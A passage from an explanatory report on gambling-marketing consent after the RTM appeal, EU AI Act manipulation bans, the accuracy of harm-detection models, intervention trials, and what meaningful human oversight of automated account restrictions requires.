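The objective test can still be demanding. IMGL's *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* points out that operators must keep evidence of how they obtained consent and what they told the customer. Many may fail this test. Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026) reports that 86% of UK-licensed gambling websites were breaching the GDPR. The study examined 624 sites, and the breaches concerned cookie banners, according to The News International's *86% of UK gambling sites are breaking data privacy law* (2026). On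 24% of the sites, visitors had no way to turn off tracking, so none of them had a free choice, whether or not they had a gambling problem.

### What the courts have still to decide

The Court of Appeal set aside the ruling in RTM's favour but didn't dismiss his claim. It said the case must return to the High Court and invited further argument about which issues to send back. It left open whether his July 2017 opt-in met the four requirements, and whether SBG's 2018 process generally produced valid consent. RTM also claims that SBG used his data unfairly, collected too much of it and kept it too long. He argues that stricter rules for sensitive data applied because his profile revealed a gambling problem with mental health implications.

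RTM then asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, which it granted in part on 28 September 2026. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists three issues: whether consent is purely objective, and two points about the Court of Appeal's procedure. It doesn't specify which of them the justices will consider. If they consider the first, they could restore some role for the customer's state of mind.

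Even under the Court of Appeal's test, a customer in RTM's position has other arguments. If she tells an operator that she can't control her gambling, ticking a consent box afterwards might no longer count as "unambiguous" consent. Lord Justice Warby also suggested that using a customer's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something was overbearing her will. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's code. RTM hadn't argued his case this way; his complaints of unfairness were about SBG's privacy notices.

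A company can also process data without consent if this is necessary for its "legitimate interests", and SBG relied on this as an alternative justification for profiling. But SBG's barrister accepted that a gambling company can't use this justification to market to a problem gambler if it has reason to know that he is one.

### Consent, fairness and protection

The appeal judges decided what counts as consent, which is only one of three questions that RTM's story raises. They did not find that SBG treated him properly.

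| Question | What the answer depends on | Position after the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer consent? | What she did, and what the operator had told her | The test is objective; neither her addiction nor the operator's knowledge of it matters |
| Did the operator use her data fairly? | How it used the data, and arguably what it knew or should have known about her | Undecided |
| Should the operator have protected her? | Its licence conditions and, in some cases, the law of negligence | Not part of the appeal |

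Consent, fair use of data and protection from harm are separate questions, and the answers can differ for the same customer. An operator that emails a monthly newsletter to a customer who never opted in lacks her consent, even if the newsletter does her no harm. If she properly opted in when her risk score was 20, and the operator still sends her bonuses now that it is 90, the operator has her consent but is arguably using her data unfairly. It is probably also breaking the British rule that marketing must stop when a customer shows strong indicators of harm. An operator that sends no marketing but accepts every deposit while she loses her savings may have failed to protect her without misusing her data.

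Suing an operator for failing to protect a customer was already difficult after Calvert's case, and it has become harder. In November 2026 the High Court rejected a negligence claim by Luke Ashton's family against the company behind Betfair. The court would not treat the Gambling Commission's code as the source of a duty of care, as Tupikova reports in *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (2026). According to Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, the ruling also narrows when a court will treat an operator as having known about a customer's disorder. Enforcement is therefore mostly up to the regulator.

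### An offer timed to bring a customer back

A hypothetical customer opts in to casino offers in January, after reading a clear notice that the operator will use her betting history to personalise them. In May she stops playing. The operator's marketing system has tested offers on thousands of lapsed customers. It predicts a 2% chance that she will return if it sends her a £10 bonus on a Tuesday morning, and a 12% chance if it sends the same bonus late on payday night, so it sends the bonus on payday night. No employee chose her, the offer or the time. She comes back and loses £3,000 over the weekend.

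Her consent is probably valid under the Court of Appeal's test. Since May 2025 British operators have had to let customers choose which products they receive marketing about, and through which channels, so she may have asked for casino offers by text. But the operator didn't ask her whether it could look for the hour when she would find those offers hardest to refuse.

The operator could reply that pizza companies send their offers at dinner time, that most people who received such a bonus would ignore it, and that she could have unsubscribed. This would be a good defence if she had stopped playing because she was busy at work. But she may have stopped because her losses frightened her. A system designed solely to bring people back would treat these two cases differently only if one customer were easier to tempt, and that may be the frightened one. She couldn't have taken this into account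 when she consented in January, because neither she nor the operator knew then what would work on her in May.

The player still made the deposits, and she may owe her family an explanation if she spent the rent money. But her responsibility doesn't reduce the operator's, since two parties can each be fully to blame for different things. An employee who phoned a customer on payday, knowing that the customer was trying to quit, could hardly defend the call by saying that the customer had once agreed to receive calls. Automating the call removes an employee who might have hesitated, but the managers who set the system to maximise returning customers, without specifying whom it should leave alone, can still be held accountable.

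Automation makes it harder to say what the operator knew. The customer's risk score might have reached 85 in April, in a harm-detection system that the marketing system never checks. If the operator knew only what its staff had read, it could protect itself by keeping the two systems apart and leaving the scores unread. Asking what the operator should have known avoids this problem, because it collected the data and calculated the score. It could easily have made the marketing system check for a high score, or for a message saying that she wanted to stop, before sending her anything.

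### Manipulation that consent can't excuse

Some laws forbid a practice even if the customer has agreed to it. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their use and risk, includes two such bans in Article 5. They have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaches them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

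Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead people to make a choice they would not otherwise have made, and that choice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Both bans apply even if the operator did not intend the distortion.

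Article 5(1)(b) does not list addiction as a vulnerability. A customer could argue that gambling disorder is a disability, because the Act uses the definition from EU accessibility law, which includes long-term mental impairments. That argument might succeed for someone who has had a severe disorder for years, but probably not for someone whose gambling got out of control over two months. An argument based on debt may be easier to make. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, over-indebtedness can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness is excluded because anyone can experience it. A system that targets customers in heavy debt is therefore more likely to breach the article than one that targets lonely customers, although both might lead people to gamble more than they can afford.

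Article 5(1)(a) may fit addiction better, because it doesn't require the victim to belong to a listed group. In the payday example, the operator's own tests would be useful evidence. If 2 in 100 similar customers return when the bonus arrives on a Tuesday and 12 in 100 when it arrives on payday night, the timing accounts for about ten of the twelve. But the timing may only have made the offer more attractive, without impairing their ability to decide. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not manipulative in themselves, so an ordinary welcome-back bonus is probably safe. An operator takes a much greater risk if its system identifies customers by signs of compulsion and times its offers to defeat their attempts to stop.

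The SAFE Bet Act, a US bill sponsored by Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal, would make it unnecessary to prove manipulation. It would set federal standards for sports betting and restrict the use of AI to track individuals' betting, create personalized offers, and create products such as microbets, which are bets on small events like the next pitch in a baseball game. A sports-betting version of the payday offer would then be unlawful whether or not the customer was vulnerable, had consented, or came to any harm. The rule would also stop harmless offers to people who want them, and a ban on tracking would need an exception for harm detection, which depends on the same records.

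The sponsors reintroduced the bill in both houses of Congress in March 2025, and each house referred it to a committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

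## How well systems detect gambling harm, and what their errors cost

Letting operators track customers to protect them makes sense only if the software can identify who is being harmed. How accurate it needs to be depends on what the operator does with the result. If a customer who gambles within her means gets a pop-up about deposit limits, she loses a few seconds. If the system closes her account, she loses a legal pastime and learns that a company thinks she has an addiction. If the system misses someone who is in trouble, he may lose his savings.

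### What developers train the models to predict

An operator's records can show that a customer lost £2,000 last month, but not whether she could afford it or lied to her family about it. Because developers can't observe harm directly, they train their models to predict a stand-in for it, usually self-exclusion, questionnaire scores or expert judgement.

Self-exclusion is the most convenient measure of gambling harm, since the operator already knows who has asked to be shut out. Finkenwirth and MacDonald (2020) used it to train models on online gamblers, and reported performance between 0.65 and 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. But people exclude themselves for many reasons. Catania and Griffiths studied 7,732 self-excluded customers and found that half of those who chose a six-month exclusion had opened their accounts less than a week earlier. Almost a fifth had gambled for less than a day.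 Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, cite these results as a reason not to use self-exclusion as a measure of problem gambling. It also misses most people with gambling problems, because only a small minority of them ever exclude themselves.

Questionnaires come closer to measuring harm. The most common is the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which asks nine questions, such as whether gambling has caused the person stress or money problems. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling. People may understate their problems, especially if the operator is asking, and some hardly read the questions. Auer and Griffiths excluded 519 of their 2,130 respondents for finishing in under a minute. The score also covers all of a person's gambling. If a customer loses her rent money at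 one bookmaker and bets £5 a week at another, a developer working for the second will label her £5 bets as the behaviour of a problem gambler.

Mindway AI relies on expert judgement, so its figure of at least 87% measures agreement with experts. According to the company's *The secret to our award-winning software*, a panel of addiction experts, researchers and psychologists assessed several thousand customers' gambling patterns. Suppose 100 customers are being harmed and an expert reading their records would recognise 70 of them. Software that found 87% of those 70 would find 61, and it might not find any of the other 30.

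Gaming Laboratories International, a testing laboratory, checked Mindway's claims on a sample in August 2020, according to InterGame's *GLI tests Mindway's problem gambling claims*. This test too compared the software with manual assessments, so it supports the claim that the software agrees with experts but can't show how often the experts were right. The 87% figure also doesn't measure how many unharmed customers the software flags.

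Most models also detect harm late. Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka's *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* reviewed 31 academic studies and 11 commercial models, and concluded that most try to identify harm that has already happened. The studies that did make forecasts usually looked only as far as the next day. A late flag can still stop a customer from losing more, but it protects customers less than operators imply when they talk of prediction.

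### How accurate the models are

Researchers usually report a model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen problem gambler than to a randomly chosen customer without a problem. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A model with an AUC of 0.75 ranks the wrong customer higher in one out of four such pairs.

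In *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched the questionnaire answers of 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites to their account records. Models that used only the records had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.75, and 30 days of data worked about as well as six months. A University of Sydney summary of the study suggests that operators could therefore use such models soon after a customer registers. Adding survey answers raised the AUC to as much as 0.85. Most of the gain came from asking customers how many gambling accounts they had and how satisfied they were with their gambling. An operator's own data doesn't include this information, but the operator could ask customers for it.

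Auer and Griffiths obtained a slightly higher AUC using data from a North American site that offers lotteries, casino games, bingo and sports betting. They excluded customers who played only the lottery, leaving 963 people, of whom 168 scored 8 or more on the PGSI. Their best model used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and had an AUC of 0.789. Yet it detected only 52% of the problem gamblers in the test group, and only 23% of the customers it flagged were problem gamblers. The test group included only about 34 problem gamblers, so these percentages are imprecise. Auer works for Neccton, which supplies such software, so the modest results are, if anything, more credible.

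The same study shows why accuracy, the share of all customers a model classifies correctly, is a poor measure of how well a model detects problem gamblers. Logistic regression was the least accurate of the five methods tested, at 67%. One of the most accurate, at 83%, found just 3% of the problem gamblers. About 83% of the customers had no gambling problem, so a model that flagged nobody would have been about as accurate.

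*The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) lists the accuracy that suppliers and operators advertise for their systems: over 80% for Sustainable Interaction, 87% for Mindway and over 90% for the operator Entain. The paper explains that these figures can't be used to rank the products, because the companies may define risk differently and test on groups with different rates of harm. Some suppliers let the client decide what counts as harm. Marionneau and colleagues found that Xuvi, for example, advertised that clients could customise what its model treats as problematic.

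Among the models that used only account records, the highest AUC is 0.84, which Murch and colleagues reported in a study of 9,145 customers of the Quebec lottery company's website. Auer and Griffiths suspect that inactive customers made the task easier, since participants needed only one bet in the previous year to qualify. It is much easier to tell a regular player from someone who has almost stopped than to tell a regular player with a problem from one without.

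The Quebec study is also valuable because the researchers repeated it. *30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models* (Murch, Kairouz and French, 2023) applied the existing models to 11,258 people 30 months later, when both the customers' behaviour and their questionnaire scores had changed. The models still worked adequately, but their rates of missed cases and false flags had shifted, and the researchers had to reset the thresholds to restore them. Murch reports that the models correctly identified about 82% of higher-risk customers in both 2019 and 2022, and 72% of the others in 2019 and 74% in 2022. An operator that installs a model and leaves its threshold unchanged for 30 months can't assume the same results.

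A model is riskier to use at a company it wasn't built for. One study of 1,743 casino players in the UK, Canada and Spain found that models could work in a country whose data they hadn't been trained on, although local data improved them. But Ghaharian and colleagues note that patterns of risk carry over only to a limited extent from one gambling brand to another. An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups of customers, such as men and women.

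Models are worst at recognising moderate problems. In a French study of people who bet on sports, horse races and poker, summarised by Auer and Griffiths, a model correctly classified 85% of problem gamblers and 84% of people with no problem, but only 12% of those at moderate risk. This is a problem for an operator that wants to match the strength of its intervention to the level of risk, because it needs to identify moderate-risk customers.

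### A million customers

Even a model that performs well can be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Suppose a hypothetical operator has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 30,000 (3%) are being seriously harmed. Its model correctly flags 24,000 (80%) of them, but also wrongly flags 48,500 (5%) of the other 970,000.

Of the 30,000 customers who are being seriously harmed, the model flags 24,000 and misses 6,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 970,000 who are not, which is 48,500 people. Only about a third of the 72,500 flags are correct, because customers who are not being seriously harmed far outnumber those who are.

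Murch's 2022 figures would give a worse result. A model that found 82% of the harmed customers and wrongly flagged 26% of the others would produce 24,600 correct flags and 252,200 false ones, so about one in eleven flags would be correct. The operator could raise the threshold to reduce false flags, but would miss more harmed customers. The table shows this trade-off for the hypothetical operator, with invented but plausible rates for the other three thresholds.

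| Threshold | Share of harmed customers flagged | Share of others flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Harmed customers missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 15% | 27,000 | 145,500 | 3,000 | 16% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 24,000 | 48,500 | 6,000 | 33% |
| High | 50% | 1% | 15,000 | 9,700 | 15,000 | 61% |
| Very high | 20% | 0.1% | 6,000 | 970 | 24,000 | 86% |

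A model can be accurate enough to send messages but not nearly accurate enough to close accounts. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one spares 38,800 customers a false flag but leaves another 9,000 harmed customers undetected, so about four false flags are avoided for each additional harmed customer missed. If a flag only triggers a message, the move is a bad one, because a chance to help one harmed customer is worth irritating four others for a few seconds. If a flag closes the account, the move looks much more sensible.

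At the very high threshold, 86% of flags are correct, but closing every flagged account would still mean closing 970 by mistake. An operator that intervened only at this threshold would also do nothing for 24,000 harmed customers. Some operators may already be missing many harmed customers in this way. Marionneau and colleagues cite an evaluation of two samples of sports bettors in which fewer than 1% ever exceeded any of the risk thresholds, although problem gambling is much more common among online bettors.

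These figures describe a single round of scoring, but a real system scores customers repeatedly. If it wrongly flagged a random 5% of unharmed customers each month, 46% of unharmed customers would receive at least one false flag within a year. In practice, the system probably makes repeated mistakes about the same people, such as wealthy customers who bet large sums late at night. Fewer customers would then be affected, but each could face repeated restrictions.

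An operator can get a larger share of its flags right by applying the model only to a group in which harm is more common. Suppose it checks only its 50,000 biggest losers, and 20% of them are being harmed. With the same error rates, it would get 8,000 correct flags and 2,000 false ones, so 80% of its flags would be right. However, the error rates probably wouldn't stay the same, because heavy gamblers who are being harmed look a lot like those who aren't. Ghaharian and colleagues warn that a model that ignores how much people play may do little more than separate regular customers from occasional ones.

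The other way is to gather more evidence before doing anything drastic. The operator could send all 72,500 flagged customers the two questions that proved useful in Australia. If 70% of the harmed customers and 10% of the others gave worrying answers, that would leave 16,800 correct flags and 4,850 false ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be right. But people answer researchers more honestly than they answer a company that may restrict their account.

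### Whether the intervention helps

A correct flag helps the customer only if the intervention that follows is effective. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes and reanalyses the trial. The company started with the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most money over the previous year. The researchers formed 1,003 groups of three people who were similar in sex, age and losses. Within each group, they randomly assigned one person to receive a phone call, one a letter and one nothing.

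The callers were employees trained in motivational interviewing, a style of conversation that helps people find their own reasons to change. They asked customers to guess their losses over the past year, offered to tell them the real figure, and helped those who wanted to set a limit or take a break. Calls lasted six minutes on average. The letter gave similar information and asked similar questions.

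*The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* measured theoretical loss, the amount a customer bets multiplied by the company's average margin on each game. This removes the effect of luck. Over the first 12 weeks, theoretical loss fell by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% among those who received nothing. Over the full 12 months, the falls were 30%, 13% and 7%, so the effect of the call lasted well.

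The 12-month figures probably overstate the effect of a calling programme. They cover only the 596 of 1,003 groups in which the company spoke to the person assigned a phone call and delivered the letter to the person assigned one. People who take such a call may be readier to change than people who don't. The trial also measured gambling only at Norsk Tipping, so it would have missed any gambling that customers moved to foreign websites. Jonsson was an external researcher on the project but also worked for Sustainable Interaction, the company behind one of the accuracy claims above.

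Among heavy casino players, the phone call reduced gambling more than the letter did, but the researchers found no difference between the two among heavy lottery players. At the end of the call, staff judged that 58% of the casino players were motivated to change, compared with 26% of the lottery players. An operator with a limited budget for calls should probably spend it on casino customers.

A Swedish study found smaller benefits. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,420 customers whom the company Svenska Spel had reached by phone with 1,504 who hadn't answered after three attempts. In the following four weeks, 10% of the first group set a limit, against 5% of the second, and 11% excluded themselves, against 8%. More of the first group also stopped gambling altogether, 18% against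 15%, but that difference could have been due to chance. The study was not a randomised trial, and people who answer the phone may differ from people who don't. Three of the four researchers worked for Svenska Spel.

Automated messages are much cheaper, and there is some evidence that they work. Auer and Griffiths cite their own earlier research, in which players spent less money and time gambling after receiving personalised messages about rising spending, high losses, playing at night or chasing losses. They also report that spending falls after players set limits. That is weak evidence about limits an operator imposes, because people who choose a limit have often already decided to cut down. The Norwegian letter is perhaps the best guide to what a good automated message can achieve, since software could have written and sent it. The letter worked better than no contact, but less than half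 as well as a call.

Calls are expensive. *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator* reports that two to three full-time employees made the Swedish calls. They reached the 1,420 customers over eight months, or roughly 60 to 90 each per month. At that rate, the hypothetical operator would need between 70 and 100 employees to reach all 72,500 flagged customers within a year. If each employee cost £40,000, the calls would cost £2.8 million to £4 million, or about £40 to £55 per customer. This is probably why companies prefer messages. Mindway's chief executive recommends that clients phone customers who may have a problem, but many send an email or pop-up instead, according to *Know When to Fold 'Em*.

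### The argument from speed

The best argument for letting a system act alone is that staff often arrive too late. A customer who loses £400 an hour chasing losses from 2 a.m. until the compliance team arrives at 9 a.m. would lose £2,800. If only one in three automatic pauses in play were correct, the operator would save one such customer £2,800 while interrupting two others who were enjoying themselves. Many people would accept that trade-off, perhaps including the two who were interrupted.

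A pause also blocks deposits from every customer it is applied to, whereas a customer can ignore a call or delete a message. Norsk Tipping spoke to only 633 of the 1,003 customers it meant to phone, and Svenska Spel failed to reach about as many people as it spoke to.

Software applies the same threshold to every customer, however many it has already checked, and it interrupts big spenders too unless someone has programmed it not to. Staff and existing processes can miss cases that seem obvious afterwards. In March 2025 the British regulator fined Corbett Bookmakers £686,070, partly for failing to identify that a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days might be at risk. A simple rule about total stakes could have caught this without any machine learning.

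Published research offers little evidence that systems can detect harm quickly. All 31 academic studies that Marionneau and colleagues reviewed combined their data into longer periods, typically between one and twelve months. A model that can identify a probable gambling problem from a month of play can't necessarily predict that a customer will lose her savings tonight. ACMA notes that AI systems can monitor play continuously and intervene automatically, but this doesn't show that their rapid decisions are accurate. Operators may have systems that are both fast and accurate, but they have published too little for outsiders to check.

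Consistency is also a drawback when the system is wrong. An employee who misreads a payment record makes a mistake about one customer, but if a software update causes the system to misread that kind of record, it can pause thousands of accounts before staff arrive at work.

The most serious objection is that the data leave out much of what separates a harmed customer from an unharmed one. Two people might each deposit £5,000 in a week, one from an inheritance and the other from a payday loan. If their records are identical, even a better model can't tell them apart, but an employee can phone and ask where the money came from. The employee can also help customers exclude themselves from other gambling sites, which matters because a pause at one operator does not stop a customer from opening an account at another. Neither the Norwegian trial nor the Swedish study tested whether forced pauses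 or closures reduce harm.

The need to act quickly is therefore a strong reason to let the system impose a short pause, but a weak reason to let it close an account. The customer who started losing at two in the morning needs something to stop her before nine, when an employee can phone her. After that, there is time to find out whether the system was right before closing her account.

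## What human oversight has to consist of

Companies and lawmakers use the term "human oversight" for two roles that address quite different mistakes. An employee who starts work at nine can phone a customer whose deposits the system paused overnight and lift the pause if it was a mistake, but she can't undo the hours when he couldn't deposit. Her manager sees only monthly totals, but he can change the threshold at which the system pauses any customer's deposits.

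### Four kinds of oversight

A person can decide each case before anything happens to the customer, review a decision after it takes effect, supervise the system as a whole, or switch it off.

| Kind of oversight | What it can do about deposit pauses | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding each case | Stop a wrong pause before it reaches the customer | Act at 2 a.m. if nobody is on duty |
| Reviewing afterwards | Lift a wrong pause early | Prevent the pause, or find customers the system missed |
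| Supervising the system | Reduce future mistakes by changing the model or threshold | Help the customer who is locked out today |
| Switching it off | Stop a fault from spreading to more accounts | Protect customers while the system is off |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the terms engineers use for some of these roles. A person who approves each decision is "in the loop", one who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions is "on the loop", and one who sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance is "over the loop".

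An operator usually needs several kinds of oversight at once. Suppose a software update makes a harm-detection model ignore deposits from one type of e-wallet. Staff who review pauses will not notice the fault, because the pauses they see still look reasonable and the customers the model misses never reach them. Someone comparing this week's flags with last week's for each payment method could find it in an afternoon.

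Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue for at least three layers of oversight: people who correct individual outputs in real time, people who watch the system's behaviour over weeks and redesign it, and compliance staff who enforce legal and contractual duties. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an operator can't show that its oversight works by producing an organisation chart. They also distinguish three levels of what oversight can achieve. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails, for example when the feed of deposit data breaks. At the second, which is harder, a person spots a wrong output from a system that seems to be working. At the third and hardest, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

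### Two conditions for meaningful control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and many governments endorsed it before anyone had defined it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it. They point out that a person can be in the loop without being in control, for instance if her whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, which they adapt from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

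A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. One test is to ask what the system would have done if the facts had been different. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that had learned to tell wolves from huskies. Its results were good, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

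A harm-detection model can make the same kind of mistake. If most of the harmed customers in its training data played at three in the morning, it may give a high risk score to a nurse who bets £5 when her shift ends. The reason for a deposit pause is that the customer is losing control, so the pause should happen if and only if she is. Software can't meet this condition for the customer who deposited £600 if her records would look the same whether she was chasing losses or had switched bookmakers.

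However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the whole arrangement, including the people who operate it. If an employee phones the customer the next morning and lifts the pause when she hears a good explanation, the arrangement can respond to a fact that the software has no data on. An employee who reads only the score doesn't make the arrangement any more responsive to such facts.

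A system can meet the tracking condition by responding to bad reasons. Suppose a commercial director has the system reliably exempt VIP customers from pauses. The system is responding to her reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. The definition leaves open which values the system should serve. Treating her reasons as irrelevant because a British licence requires the operator to minimise harm would therefore take a separate judgement about those values.

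Tracing requires that an outcome can be linked to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for its effects. This person needn't have been present when the outcome occurred. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink.

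A wrong pause can be traced to a manager who studied the test results and chose a threshold of 80. It is harder to trace if the manager accepted the supplier's default setting without reading anything, and the supplier didn't know that the operator would use the score to block deposits. Both contributed to the pause, but neither understood the whole arrangement. They may still be to blame for their ignorance, as a drunk driver is to blame for drinking.

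Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think that people who use such systems should check beforehand whether they can do their duty with them. A pilot who skips this check and then finds that the cockpit's design prevents him from avoiding a collision may be responsible for the crash. But he relies on engineers and inspectors to make the check possible. By the same reasoning, a manager who asks staff to review pauses should first find out whether they have the time and information to do it.

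### The British rule

In Britain, paragraph 11 of social responsibility code provision 3.4.3 requires gambling operators to act automatically on strong indicators of harm. The Gambling Commission makes the provision a condition of most online licences. The same paragraph requires an operator that applies automated processes to "manually review their operation in each individual customer's case" and to let the customer contest any automated decision that affects her. These duties have applied since September 2022.

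The Gambling Commission's formal guidance, in effect since 31 October 2023, describes how a system might immediately block gambling or deposits, or set a deposit limit. The restriction can stay in place until a member of staff has considered the case and chosen a final action, which may be to keep the block.

The code requires a manual review for each customer, but the guidance requires one only for customers who object. Under the guidance, if a decision is solely automated and significantly affects the customer, the operator must tell her about it and about her right to contest it. If she contests it, staff must carry out a "substantive (manual) review", but such a review "is not required in every case".

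The code and the guidance are consistent if they are about different reviews. Staff could briefly check in every case that the process had worked properly, for example that it used the right customer's deposits, and reconsider the decision fully only when a customer objected. This reading is plausible because the code refers to reviewing how the processes operated. But operators must comply with the code, whereas they only have to take the guidance into account, so an operator whose staff looked at nothing until someone complained would probably be in breach of the code.

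The guidance also gives "disrupting customer choice" as an example of a significant effect. This suggests that the gambling regulator would treat many deposit pauses as significant decisions, though data protection law leaves it unclear whether they are.

### The European rule

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It doesn't require a person to look at every case, but the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

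According to *Article 14*, a page on a website that tracks the Act, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Annex III lists fields such as recruitment and credit scoring but not gambling, so most harm-detection systems probably fall outside Article 14. British operators also aren't subject to the Act for their British customers.

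Article 14 is still useful as a description of the abilities a reviewer needs, but it does not specify how many cases she should check. Gibraltar's draft rule on overriding decisions has a similar limit. The British code specifies when a person must look at a case but contains little about what she must be able to do. Neither the British nor the European rule sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum share of errors that reviewers may miss.

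Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act makes the provider, the company that develops the system, responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The provider can put a warning on the reviewer's screen, but the operator decides how much time she has to act on it.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known critique of these rules, though it predates most of them. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He found that none of the policies rested on good evidence that people could do what was required of them.

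The evidence Green collected showed people making mistakes both when they accepted an algorithm's output and when they overrode it. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. In the United States, judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which increased detention. Green also repeats an old observation from research on automation, that organisations adopt software because it outperforms people at a task and then ask the same people to check its work.

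Green's second complaint was that a promise of human review makes a bad system look safe, and moves the blame from the leaders who bought it to the staff who operate it. He wanted agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed review works, and to get public approval before using it. He was writing about governments, and by "human oversight" he meant judgement about individual cases, so his criticism doesn't extend to supervising a system as a whole. He also mentioned an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

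Newer experiments mostly support his doubts, though they don't all find that people defer to machines. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment for which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly assigned 477 participants to receive advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, 474 to receive advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 460 to receive none.

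The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without advice they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men, even though they had been warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

But the professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to accept a system's advice, rather than automation bias. The AI's bias still affected the professionals' choices, so an operator can't conclude that its staff are correcting the system's mistakes just because they reject many of its recommendations.

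The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that participants often put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. In interviews after the study, they saw themselves as representing the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer at a bookmaker might similarly hesitate to pause the account of a customer who brings in a lot of money.

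Other experiments found much more deference. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés of similar quality for 16 occupations, giving them four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Without AI, or with advice that favoured no racial group, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

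*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people catch different kinds of error. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions, and planted errors in some of them. Participants corrected 82% of the figures with a mistake such as swapped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. They spent about 55 seconds on each table, whether or not the AI's figure was right.

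A gambling reviewer might have the same difficulty. She would probably notice if the system paused the wrong account, but she would be less likely to notice if it counted a refund as a new deposit, because she would have to know how the model treats refunds.

Beck and colleagues also found that participants reported fewer errors if they then had to enter the correct figure. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they let fewer errors through. Extra work will also discourage an employee from lifting a pause if she must write a justification to lift it but can confirm it with one click. The operator could ask for the same short note in both cases.

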